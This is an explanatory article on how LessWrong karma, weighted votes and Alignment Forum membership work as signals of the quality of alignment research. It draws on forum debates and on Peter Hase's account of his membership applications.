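# Karma and Alignment Forum membership as signals of research quality

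## Why do forum votes stand in for peer review in alignment theory?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers in most technical fields publish in journals and conference proceedings, whose editors send each manuscript to a few experts before accepting it. Much of the theoretical work on alignment appears instead as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote posts up or down after publication. A post's karma is the sum of these votes, with an established user's vote counting for more than a newcomer's. Readers who can't check a post's mathematics often can judge its quality only by its karma and by whether it appeared on the Alignment Forum, where a small invited membership can post freely and bring in other people's work.

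### The forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the older site, in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its users write about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Some of them worked on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose, but academics who followed a link to one of their posts found it next to threads on polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. So in March 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, opened a separate site for the problems on its research agenda. It announced the site in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Many of the first contributors came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory, according to *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015).

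The Alignment Forum replaced that site three years later. When the beta opened in July 2018, Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, explained that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter, and that MIRI's approach was only one of several whose researchers needed to talk to each other. The full launch came on 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that everything on the new forum also appears on LessWrong, that one account works on both, and that forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum also has its own karma score, which Arnold hoped would "more closely represent what technical researchers think". Users read the Alignment Forum mark as a rank from the start, and one commenter on the announcement hated the "explicit status stratification" and asked the developers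 to at least hide it.

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, is also relevant because of its software. It relaunched on LessWrong's code in November 2018, and its staff thanked the LessWrong team for the code in *Welcome to the new forum* (2018). Etherington (*EA Forum Update*, 2026) reports that the two sites ran the same code until recently, with different settings and developers, and that the EA Forum is now moving to its own. The two sites therefore had much the same voting system for most of their history. This makes the EA Forum the best available substitute where nobody has measured voting on LessWrong, though its readers and subjects are different.

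### A subject without a venue

Agent foundations is the work that depends most on the forums. It is mathematical and conceptual research on what idealized agents are and how they reason, done with AI alignment in view. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach goals. Typical topics, going by *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), include decision theory, bounded rationality (how to reason with limited time and memory) and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they are trying to model).

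*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) gives a researcher's view of why alignment theory would be hard to publish. Altair spends his days reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment, since the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. His work also differs from pure mathematics, where a researcher can pick any axioms and see what follows. Altair needs theorems about the right object, and he and his colleagues are still working out which object that is. He takes as his model Alan Turing, who precisely defined computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

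In a reply longer than the post itself, a self-described outsider argued that nearly all elegant mathematics describes nothing in the world, and that people remember Turing because he is one of the exceptions. The outsider added that humans and current AI models are both available as test cases, so no one has reason to trust a theory of agency that can't be tested on either. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking from first principles gave science information theory and much of relativity. Whoever is right, a theory of agency is hard to referee, because a referee can check a proof line by line but must use judgement to decide whether a definition captures what an agent is, and informed people disagree about that.

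Existing venues handle alignment theory poorly. Machine-learning conferences favour papers that improve a benchmark score, and MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, describe work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit such a conference. In a follow-up under the same title (2026), the journal's organisers add that conference reviewers come from a restricted pool and work in a rush, while traditional journals often lack knowledge of the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Workshops accept these papers, but they filter poorly and do little for a researcher's career.

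These people are founding a journal, so they have a strong incentive to describe the alternatives unfavourably. Some of the gap also comes from mutual dislike. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an update on a conference publication meant to connect academia and alignment research, reports that academics find alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to repeating it. Alignment researchers find academia slow, incremental and obsessed with credentials, so many theorists weren't eager for a journal. The organisers think both sides have a point.

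Readers who treat karma as a kind of refereeing are using the Alignment Forum as its developers intended. At the launch in 2018, the developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum now looked more promising because it allowed faster and more thorough review. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum's 2021 guide, lists the advantages as immediate publication, easy sharing by link, and "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')".

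Still, a referee reads an assigned paper and has to give reasons, while a voter chooses which posts to open, gives no reasons, and may not have read the whole post. Comments can make up the difference, and on some posts they do so very well. But the journal's organisers, in their follow-up, call the feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven and illegible", and say deep expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work. If that's right, a low-karma theory post may have no public assessment except its karma, and careful criticism goes to posts that readers had already noticed.

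### How much of the theory is on the forum

The best count of where alignment research appears is now several years old. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the preprint server most machine-learning researchers use. They used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts, and an algorithm to sort them into five groups by similarity. They then named each group based on who wrote in it and which words recurred. Theoretical work (the groups they labelled alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance) tended to be on the forum, while applied work, on training agents by trial and error or on language models, tended to be on arXiv.

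The ratio of three forum posts to one paper may be misleading because the arXiv list may be missing many papers. The list grew out of a 2020 bibliography, and the team noticed a suspicious drop in papers after 2019. They trained a classifier to find missing papers, and it identified 4,621 more candidates. If all of these were counted, there would be far more arXiv papers than forum posts. But the classifier was only fairly good. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment papers merely cite, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four.

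The evidence for the split between theory and application is stronger, with two reservations. Forum posts often lack abstracts, so the team used their opening paragraphs instead, and some of the distance between the groups may come from differences in style. Some of the arXiv papers added late also fell between foundations and applied work, so theory may have been slightly less concentrated on the forum than it first appeared. Even so, the pattern fits the journal founders' account of missing venues, and the team that found it had no journal to promote.

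Kirchner and colleagues also found that a few people wrote much of the foundations work. Stuart Armstrong is named on 154 of the 988 articles in that group, Scott Garrabrant on 95, Abram Demski on 94, John Wentworth on 57 and someone writing as "Diffractor" on 44. Together these make up 45 percent of the group, or a little less if some of the five wrote articles together. In the group on language models and similar tools, the top five names account for at most 13 percent. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone writes equally often to nearly 1 when one person writes everything, was highest for foundations.

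The few people best able to judge a foundations post are largely the people who write them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 620 full-time researchers in the whole technical field. It lists ten people in MIRI's agent foundations group and gives 2024 as the year the group closed. So when a foundations post gets a hundred votes, most of the voters can't be specialists in its subject.

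Later counts are bigger but don't repeat the comparison. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) draws on a year of Alignment Forum posts, arXiv alignment papers and LessWrong posts about AI. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected about 3,300 links and kept about 800, against 300 the year before and 200 the year before that, partly because the field had grown and partly because they had looked harder. It doesn't split the counts between forum and arXiv. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out the forums and names this as a limitation. The division that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022 therefore can't be taken as a description of the field today.

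### Four things "quality" can mean

A theory post can be good in at least four ways, and posts that are good in one way fall short in another more often than one might expect. It therefore helps to specify which kind of quality we mean before asking whether karma tracks it.

Research can be correct in the sense that its proofs and arguments hold. In agent foundations, correctness also requires that the definitions fit what they are meant to describe, which is harder to establish. The outsider who commented on Altair's post was worried that a theorem could be flawless but describe the wrong object.

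Novelty is one form of research quality, and academics complain that alignment work often lacks it because it repeats older results. Voters have trouble catching this, since a reader who doesn't know the older literature in economics or control theory can't recognise a rediscovery.

A paper can be useful to specialists without being novel. When someone asked the organisers of *Proceedings of ILIAD* whether a paper sorting the existing definitions of "agent" would be in scope, they said they would love one. Their test was whether at least a few researchers would find the paper significantly more useful than what was already available.

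Specialists' tastes are a poor guide to what can be useful to the average reader, who wants to understand the problem and won't be extending the proof. *Welcome & FAQ!* reproduces a survey in which 34 early Alignment Forum users rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of posts. New theoretical research averaged 4.4 out of 5, and clearer explanations of existing research averaged 3.7. A newcomer might well reverse the order, and one more or less did. The guide lists "Embedded Agents", from the sequence *Embedded Agency*, among the forum's top-voted posts and puts the sequence first on its list for beginners. A reader who took that advice in late 2021 commented that it had been a confusing introduction, though they came to appreciate it later. That's only one person, but their opinion improved because they had changed, since the post was still the same.

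### Proxies and correlations

People use karma as a proxy because they can't easily measure what they care about. LessWrong's developers acknowledge this. They run an Annual Review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. The notice about it that appears with posts such as *Announcing ILIAD* reads, "Hopefully, the review is better than karma at judging enduring value."

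Noise and bias both make proxies less accurate. Noise is luck, such as which twenty people happened to be online that evening. It raises some posts' scores and lowers others', and matters less as more people vote. Bias shifts the scores of a whole class of posts in the same direction. If a famous name added thirty points regardless of content, doubling the number of voters wouldn't help and might make things worse.

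Researchers usually report how well a proxy works as a correlation coefficient, *r*. To compare karma with expert ratings, for example, they multiply each post's distance above or below the average karma by its distance above or below the average rating. They then average these products over all posts and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the posts fall exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they fall on a falling one, and at 0 a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other.

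Intermediate correlations are easy to overrate. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter. If both measures follow bell curves and two posts are drawn at random, the one with more karma also has the higher expert rating 60 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.3, 67 percent at 0.5 and 80 percent at 0.8, compared with 50 percent by chance.

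Most posts get modest karma and a few get enormous totals, which can dominate a correlation calculated from raw scores. Careful analysts therefore often take logarithms first or correlate the posts' ranks instead. The correlation will also usually be lower among posts that have all passed some filter, such as promotion to the Alignment Forum, than across the whole site, because the filter has already removed much of the variation in quality. A high correlation between two sets of votes may exist only because the same people voted in both.

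## How does a vote become a karma score?

A post's karma score on LessWrong is the total points from its upvotes minus the total from its downvotes, and it appears between the two voting arrows. Users click an arrow once for a normal vote or hold it down for a strong one. The site gives each vote a number of points based on how much karma the voter has earned from their own posts and comments.

### From clicks to points

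A LessWrong page by jimrandomh and others lists what each vote is worth. Each voter has the strength given in the highest row they have reached.

| Voter's karma (at least) | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
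| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has an identical table. Older descriptions give users with 25,000 karma a normal vote of 3 points, but LessWrong's developers capped normal votes at 2 points in February 2020.

If four users with 10,000 karma each strongly upvote a post, they add 36 points, which is more than the total from thirty newcomers adding one point each. If the same four click once instead of holding the button, they add 8, though their opinion of the post may be the same. Voting habits can even outweigh seniority, since someone with 100 karma who strong-votes everything adds 3 points each time, while a veteran who clicks once adds 2.

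The strong-vote column roughly follows a logarithm, so past the first few rows a user usually needs about twice as much karma to gain another point. The developers chose the numbers by feel. The one who wrote them later agreed that the steps between 11 and 13 points don't fit the curve, but couldn't remember the reason. The top rows may well have no users in them. In one discussion of the table, a user looked up Yudkowsky and found his strong vote was worth 13 points.

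Users' karma is a sum of weighted votes, so each upvote a user receives can help make their own votes count for more. One strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma gives a newcomer the 10 points they need for a stronger vote. The developers once planned to take this further with an "Eigenkarma" system, in which a vote's weight would depend on how many trustworthy users had upvoted the voter. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, which set out plans for the rebuilt site, proposed the system as a defence against trolls. A commenter on *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview* wanted that trust to start from a few accounts named in the site's settings, since otherwise anyone could create fake accounts to vouch for each other. The same commenter wasn't sure that a vote on a comment should count as a vote on the person, because people who write good comments might make bad moderators.

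LessWrong's current system treats a vote on a comment as a vote on the person who wrote it. It also doesn't separate karma by subject. The site accepts posts on practically any topic, and a user who earned 10,000 karma with essays on productivity has the same 9-point vote on a theorem as one who earned it by proving theorems.

### The Alignment Forum score

Work on the Alignment Forum has a second karma score, which LessWrong marks with an omega. A single vote can change both scores. The change in ordinary karma depends on the voter's LessWrong karma, and the change in Alignment Forum karma depends on the voter's Alignment Forum karma. A developer explained at the 2018 launch that users can start earning Alignment Forum karma, and voting with it, as soon as someone promotes any of their work there. They don't have to be invited members, so the second score can include non-members' votes.

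If the thresholds in the table apply to both scores, one strong vote from a user with 10,000 LessWrong karma and 100 Alignment Forum karma adds 9 points to the LessWrong score and 3 to the Alignment Forum score. The Alignment Forum score is better targeted because users can't gain voting strength in it by writing essays on productivity. But that strength is the same across specialties, so a researcher who earned Alignment Forum karma with experiments on language models has just as strong a vote on decision theory.

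Nor is it a second opinion, because the votes behind it also count toward ordinary karma.

### What the total leaves out

A post can reach 36 karma because four people liked it, because thirty-six did, or because a hundred voted and disagreed. Hovering over the score shows how many people voted, but that only partly reveals how they voted. If a post has more than twice as many points as votes, someone must have cast a strong upvote, because a normal vote is never worth more than 2 points. That strong upvote may be the author's own, which the site adds to a new post by default. If a post has fewer points than votes, someone must have voted it down.

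Beyond that, the score and vote count show little about how people voted. If the 36 points came from twelve votes, they could be ten normal upvotes of 2 points and two strong upvotes of 8, or six strong upvotes of 9 and six strong downvotes of 3. In the second case, half the voters disliked the post, though its score and vote count are the same as in the first.

LessWrong could display upvotes and downvotes separately. In the comments on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a developer says they tried this and had a bad experience every time they saw a downvote, whereas the combined figures felt fine. Another user strongly preferred to see the downvotes, and had sometimes tried to write posts that would attract both upvotes and downvotes.

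A reader can badly misjudge how many people downvoted a post, as a case from the EA Forum shows. Arepo (2022) complained about weighted votes in *Revisiting the karma system*, and one reader commented that the post had drawn "a fair number of downvotes". About five hours later, Charles He looked up the individual votes in the site's data and found fifteen upvotes and two downvotes, one of them strong. He warned that the count might be slightly off, and a few people may have withdrawn votes in the meantime, but the downvotes probably came from only a couple of people.

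Even a full breakdown of the votes wouldn't show what the voters meant. LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, but some vote to move the score toward a total they think is right. A user in the 2018 thread imagined two comments by newcomers that each deserved about 10 points. If one stood at 10 and the other at 18, this user might leave the first alone and strongly downvote the second. A critic objected that votes should express people's own preferences, and that target voting makes the final score depend on the order in which voters arrive. Defenders replied that if everybody ignored the current total, karma would largely measure how many people had read the post. The critic came to think that target voting might convey more information. A theory post that has stayed at 40 may have had few readers, or many readers who thought 40 was about right.

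### Why LessWrong added strong votes

The rebuilt LessWrong already gave experienced users heavier votes when its developers tried strong votes on a test server in 2018. They had noticed that people upvote for two reasons. A reader might want to encourage someone for saying a good thing at that point in a conversation, or might think a comment is important enough that everyone should see it. Because the same kind of vote served both purposes, people who came later for the most useful comments had to search through ones that had only been timely.

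The developers also disliked that people who thought hard about their votes had no more influence than people who clicked casually. Users cast a strong vote by holding down the button, which takes a moment. The developers hoped that this small inconvenience, together with good faith, would make users save strong votes for what mattered.

Users quickly pointed out that an honour system rewards people who ignore it, since a voter who strong-votes everything gets several times the influence of an equally experienced voter who holds back. Strong votes were live by 1 July, when *LW Update 2018-07-01* announced that the developers would probably make a user's strong votes weaker the more often they cast them. The published table doesn't include this reduction.

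It is therefore still up to voters to use strong votes sparingly. In the LessWrong comments below the table, one user checked six weeks of their own votes and found they had strongly upvoted between 5 and 25 percent of posts, but hardly any comments. Another had begun to strong-vote more and thought it a bad habit. Some users with 10-point votes say they use them less than they used to, because 10 points is a huge amount on a comment. But people who discuss voting etiquette are probably more scrupulous than most, so we can't infer much about other voters from their habits.

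Another early complaint came from a user who could no longer tell whether 100 points came from ten people or fifty, and who asked for a cap of 5 points per vote. The developers were happy to lose some information about the number of voters. They thought authors who chased that number would write clickbait, or posts too bland for anyone to dislike, and they wanted karma to reward what thoughtful users considered really good.

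### Should experienced users count for more?

In a comment under the table on LessWrong, a user recalls that the developers wanted weighted voting partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. Habryka, one of those developers, defends the system by comparing it with Reddit, where everyone's vote counts the same. He argues that the most upvoted posts in most Reddit communities often have little to do with the community's subject, because they reached Reddit's front page and picked up votes from strangers. He thinks weighted voting makes scores more stable and ought to increase people's trust in them.

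This is a good argument against letting casual visitors decide what a specialist site is about, but it gives no reason to think that a regular user with 25,000 karma judges a proof better than one with 500. Most rows in the table concern differences of that kind.

That needs a second argument, that high-karma users are better informed. On the EA Forum, Stefan Schubert commented on Arepo's post that he would like the gap in voting power to be even wider, since he learns more from what the best-informed users think. Arepo replied that the forum covers many specialist subjects, and that nobody goes to a Fields Medal-winning mathematician to learn improvised theatre. Schubert answered that many posts are general, and that he expects powerful voters to stay away from topics they don't know. His answer may hold for a forum about charity, but it holds less well for agent foundations, where few posts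 are general. If scrupulous voters there stayed away from unfamiliar mathematics, most posts would get hardly any votes.

Both men agreed that karma partly measures how much people write. Another EA Forum user, Michael St. Jules, thought he ranked high mainly because he had written many comments that got one or two normal upvotes each. LessWrong's developers had noticed the same problem in 2018 and called it grinding. People upvote far more readily than they downvote, so almost any activity adds to a user's total. The developers considered making each downvote count two or three times as much against a user's karma. A fairly new user objected that the site already seemed cold and that harsher penalties would drive similar users away. The developers wanted newcomers to feel rewarded, but karma also determines how much influence a user has on the site.

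Critics worry most about what happens when that say builds on itself. If people upvote views they share, the holders of popular views gain karma and stronger votes, and then push the same views higher. When the EA Forum was about to adopt the system in 2018, one user warned that a minority with 20 percent of the voting power could watch its share shrink year after year. The forum's staff replied with a simple model. Suppose half of all users have a strong vote of 1 point, a quarter have 2, an eighth have 3, and so on. The average strength is then

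1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

If people cast votes in proportion to their vote strength, the average vote is worth 3 points. The conclusion was that weighting votes affects karma scores only slightly.

The averages are right, but they don't show how the points are distributed. In the second version of the model, about 3 percent of users have a strong vote of 6 or more, and if everyone casts only strong votes, those users supply a little over a quarter of all points. They can decide the outcome on a post with a dozen votes, though they don't dominate one with two hundred. One EA Forum user worked out that three strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points outweigh nine normal upvotes of 2 points each, leaving a comment at −6 even though three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. Theory posts with few voters are most exposed to this.

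St. Jules argued that one well-placed strong downvote could push a post off the EA Forum's front page. Citing LessWrong's usage data, Habryka replied that this is rarely a problem there, because many of the most active voters read a list of all posts, where a negative score attracts slightly more attention than a low positive one. St. Jules pointed out that a strong downvote may well leave a post with a low positive score, which doesn't attract attention.

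Czynski's *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* raises a different objection, which would hold even if powerful voters were nearly always right. Respected users used to influence others mainly through what they wrote. Weighted votes also let them lend their standing to whatever they upvote, and everyone knows that everyone else can see the score. Czynski compares this to a party game in which players score by writing down the same answers as each other. Asked to name insects, they should write "spider" even though they all know it isn't one, because they expect the others to write it. Similarly, readers may come to act as though the big names are always right, even if no reader believes it. Czynski wanted LessWrong to rank posts by unweighted votes and to stop counting comments toward vote strength.

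Several commenters thought this proved too little. If people with better judgement tend to earn more karma, weighting improves the scores, and that gain could outweigh the harm from social proof. One defender listed writers who had arrived as unknowns and earned a reputation under the system, including Wentworth, one of the most prolific authors in alignment foundations. The list shows that newcomers can rise, but it is weak evidence against a charge of groupthink because it can't include people who gave up. A user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong partly sided with Czynski, calling social proof a big downside, though not necessarily big enough to outweigh the benefits. They were embarrassed not to have foreseen it.

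In April 2025, the EA Forum asked its users whether vote power should scale with karma (Howard, 2025, *Poll*). Ten of the surviving comments show where their author stood on the scale from disagreement to agreement. Seven favor scaling and three oppose it, but four of the seven are only slightly more than halfway to full agreement. Several other commenters liked the principle but thought the current gap in vote power was too wide. One, whose strong vote was worth 8 points compared with a newcomer's 2, suggested 4 or 5 instead.

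Supporters said that weighting votes by karma keeps moderation manageable and that high-karma users have good taste. A sceptic replied that volunteers moderate a Reddit community about Excel that is roughly three times as active as the forum. Bob Jacobs, the firmest opponent, said that when he spoke out against "human biodiversity" (the doctrine that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence), people also downvoted his earlier writing, and he lost voting power. The forum bans mass downvoting and its staff can investigate, but Jacobs thought smaller-scale retaliation would go unnoticed. He also cautioned against treating the comments as a poll, because people whom the karma system had driven away weren't there to answer.

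Measuring how strongly voting power correlates with good judgement would settle the dispute. In the EA Forum discussion *Please don't vote brigade*, one user proposed flattening the scale to 3 points for a strong vote and 1 for a normal vote once a user has 1,000 karma. Another doubted that the link between voting power and good judgement was either very strong or close to zero. Under Arepo's post, the user Linch suggested ranking the same posts by weighted and by unweighted karma and checking which ranking was better, but this would require an independent measure of the posts' quality.

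## Who may post on the Alignment Forum, and who decides?

The Alignment Forum's administrators choose its members personally, rather than using vote counts to find good judges of alignment research. Everyone else needs someone's approval for their writing to appear there.

### Three ways onto the forum

A member's post goes up immediately, without review. Members can also publish on LessWrong first and move the post to the Alignment Forum later. Readers of a member's post therefore know that the administrators trust its author and that the author thought the post belonged on the Forum, but they can't tell whether anyone else read it before it went up.

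Non-members' work can appear on the forum if someone promotes it from LessWrong. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, every member can do this, but at times fewer people have been able to promote posts. When a user asked why the forum had picked up only one of their posts, an administrator listed eight people who could move a non-member's post across. They included site developers and several researchers, such as Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah. Other members could only suggest posts, and an administrator who goes by Vaniver usually handled the suggestions.

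The user had asked because the choice looked arbitrary. A comparison of decision theories was on the forum, while three posts that the user considered more relevant were not. The user wanted to know whether all the moderators had read those three and turned them down, or whether nobody had looked. The administrator thought it more likely that nobody had looked. Someone who could promote posts agreed, and admitted to using that power "pretty haphazardly". This person wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it went up. If other promoters worked the same way, an author who showed them drafts had a much better chance than an author they didn't know with an equally good post.

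Comments move from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum more easily than posts do. Any member could move a comment, and the software moved one automatically when a member replied to it from the Alignment Forum. A comment may therefore be on the forum only because a member wanted to answer it, perhaps to explain what was wrong with it.

Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work on the Alignment Forum's own site. An administrator accepts or rejects each submission within three days and explains any rejection in at least one sentence. Whatever the decision, the text appears immediately on LessWrong, where anyone can comment and the author can keep editing. Authors can also see their pending work on their profile page, according to the AI Alignment Forum's confirmation message, *Congrats! Your contribution has been submitted!*

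The administrators use the reaction on LessWrong to help them decide which posts to admit. *Welcome & FAQ!* says that a post will probably get in if several members are already discussing it there. This is a sensible way to save work, but it means that a post's karma and its place on the Alignment Forum aren't necessarily independent signs of quality, since some of the same early enthusiasm may have produced both.

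LessWrong also has its own moderators, and an unknown author's first post on alignment presumably has to get past them before it can reach the Alignment Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, reported in December 2025 that new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke LessWrong's rules on AI-generated text. To keep up, the staff rebuilt their moderation tools and experimented with automatic detectors.

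### How high is the bar?

*Welcome & FAQ!* gives the membership as about 50 to 100 people, and the copy on the AI Alignment Forum still gave that figure in November 2026. The figure dates back to at least the forum's October 2018 launch notice, which also warned that the group would grow rarely and slowly. Nobody seems to have published a newer count.

The launch notice also put the number of people working in the field at 50 to 100. If that was roughly right, membership in 2018 covered much of the profession, and a non-member was probably a student, a hobbyist or a researcher in another subject. The 2025 count found about 620 full-time researchers, of whom a hundred members would be at most one in six. Unless the page is out of date and membership has grown several times over, most professional alignment researchers are now non-members, so not being a member is much weaker evidence about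 a person than it was in 2018.

The administrators tell professionals that membership requires more than working on alignment for a living, "even if you are doing really great work". They are likely to offer it only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work. They recommend that people write a lot of good alignment content on LessWrong and take part in discussions until members regularly promote their work. They say they are so strict because every member can promote other people's work.

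An applicant can't learn from any of this what good content is. When one administrator took over adding members, they planned to read a candidate's comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?" They found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful or insightful. They had recently gone through a pile of old applications and approved three or four people. They said someone could also become a member if an administrator recognised their name from alignment work and thought the work was good, or if they attended an event whose participants the administrators wanted as members.

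These are reasonable ways to find people to trust, but they favour people whom the administrators already know. The developers saw part of the problem in 2018 and planned to recruit a moderator from each of four organisations, with the power to invite members: MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. These moderators would know their colleagues' work far better than a team of web developers. *Welcome & FAQ!* describes a different arrangement by 2021, in which the LessWrong team ran the forum and an independent board, with representatives of the major alignment organisations, oversaw major decisions.

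### Peter Hase's applications

In 2021 Peter Hase was a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase (2021) recounts that he applied through the forum's website and heard nothing, then applied again with more about his research and still heard nothing.

Hase was writing a review of interpretability research at the time, with summaries of 70 papers. His co-author, Owen Shen, was already a member and knew one of the moderators, so in December 2020 Shen asked on Hase's behalf. The moderator suggested publishing the review on LessWrong and letting the moderators promote it to the Alignment Forum. They declined because Shen could post it himself. Hase applied a third time before the review came out in April, explained the collaboration, and again got no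 reply. Shen went back to the moderator a week before publication, and Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them.

The review went up under Shen's account with Hase's name on it. Hase couldn't reply to comments on the Alignment Forum version of his paper, so Shen answered them and made the corrections. Shen asked afterwards whether the review had changed anything. A moderator said no, and thought Hase would get the same attention on LessWrong. It turned out that nobody was responsible for adding members. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and offered to raise it with the team, but soon afterwards wrote that they would be too busy for a few weeks.

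Hase, who wasn't especially upset about his own case, objected that he could reach the administrators only through a friend and that he had needed about six months to find out how membership worked. This was awkward for a forum whose founders had wanted to make the field less dependent on personal conversations with a few researchers. He asked the administrators to publish their standards and make someone accountable for applying them.

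He also thought the forum was losing contributions from people who would have improved its discussions. He expected machine-learning researchers to take the field less seriously if they heard that its main forum was closed to them, at a time when candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks. He found it strange that people had to go through a site about rationality to join a forum about AI safety. As an academic, he hadn't wanted his review to appear only on LessWrong. He also feared that the site's association with Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become a figure in the culture war after a *New York Times* article, could help to politicise AI safety as climate change had been.

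### Curators and authors

Habryka apologised and answered at length in the comments under Hase's post. Part of the problem was that Shen had contacted a moderator through Facebook Messenger, and the moderator treated the messages as chat among friends. The site's own chat button usually got an answer within a day. Hase also couldn't reply under his own review, because the developers had given that right to a post's main author and forgotten co-authors. Habryka promised to fix this within days.

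The administrators never meant to answer applications. They kept them as information for the next round of invitations, and they almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that they thought good. Habryka compared membership to being a journal's editor or sitting on a conference committee, whereas Hase had assumed it was permission to write. Most people with posts on the Alignment Forum, Habryka said, weren't members. They wrote on LessWrong, and members or administrators promoted their work.

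Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and said the website should explain it. He was fine with a high bar, but wanted to see an acceptance rate or a few examples of records that had been good enough to get in. Without that, a system so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club.

Habryka's description also surprised one of the forum's members, who had sometimes promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and didn't think of curating as something members did. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promoting. He still wanted a high bar for membership because any member could start promoting at any time. That may be a good reason to admit people carefully. But if a few users do almost all the promoting, the administrators are choosing most members for a job they hardly do, and the forum's contents depend on the taste and free time of a few people.

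Habryka defended restricting who could post because, when the developers were planning the forum, nearly all the researchers they consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one, since discussion on open forums was so poor. He thought the restriction provided almost all of the forum's benefit to those researchers. He defended the connection with LessWrong on the grounds that many of the researchers he most wanted were already reading it, and that earlier alignment forums had usually failed for lack of regular visitors. The launch notice offers some support for the connection. Asked whether it would make them contribute less or more, on a scale from 0 to 6 with 3 for no difference, 34 beta users gave an average of 3.7, and only one answered below 3. But the developers had picked these users for the beta, whereas Hase was worried about researchers who would see LessWrong's name and never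 apply.

Hase suggested trial memberships, but Habryka objected that people hate losing what they already have. Almost everyone the developers consulted expected failed candidates to be disappointed or angry, however clearly the invitation warned them. Habryka had felt the same after internships that he knew were unlikely to lead to a job. Review queues had a similar flaw, since an author might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that nobody wanted it. He had often heard people give this as a reason for avoiding journals. Explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff.

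Hase granted that trials might make everyone feel worse, though he was instinctively suspicious of a community that wouldn't hold them. He didn't accept that explanations would make authors angrier. Authors already got no reason when the forum ignored their work, and he didn't see how one sentence could be worse than that. As long as the moderators promised only one sentence, he couldn't see the harm. His argument is persuasive, and Habryka soon came to a very similar view.

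Hase also asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said that the administrators had considered it and decided it wasn't yet. He liked the review, but he would want more highly relevant papers or very strong references. He conceded that he might have a blind spot. He said interpretability researchers could publish in computer science venues much more easily than people in agent foundations could, so he and probably the other moderators had missed much of the interpretability work. He thought he might later feel "really silly" for having turned Hase down.

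This suggests that the administrators' judgement was better informed on agent foundations than on interpretability. It also shows that a respectable researcher can fail to qualify for membership for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

### Proceedings or conversation?

Hase and Habryka both compared the forum with academia and reached opposite conclusions. Habryka thought the forum was unusually open because anyone could read it, and anyone could write on LessWrong and message an administrator. He considered this less trouble than submitting to a journal. Hase pointed out that anyone may submit a paper to a conference and, if it is accepted, attend and join the discussion. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his review onto the forum.

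Shah argued that how restrictive the Alignment Forum seems depends on which part of academia it is compared with. Its rules are much more restrictive than those of a journal or a conference's published proceedings. But the forum may be more like the conversations among researchers at a conference, which are usually private, and by that comparison it is remarkably open. Shah added that outsiders wouldn't see it that way, and that the comparison with conversation didn't fit Hase's review, which was close to a publishable survey article.

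Shah also proposed dropping the word "closed" and asking separately who can read the forum and who can write for it. He had always thought the forum was easier to read than academic discussion. The thread persuaded him that it was also easier to write for. Before that, he hadn't known that anyone was carefully deciding which LessWrong posts to promote. Shah was one of the best-informed people in the discussion, so if he hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission, probably few newcomers had.

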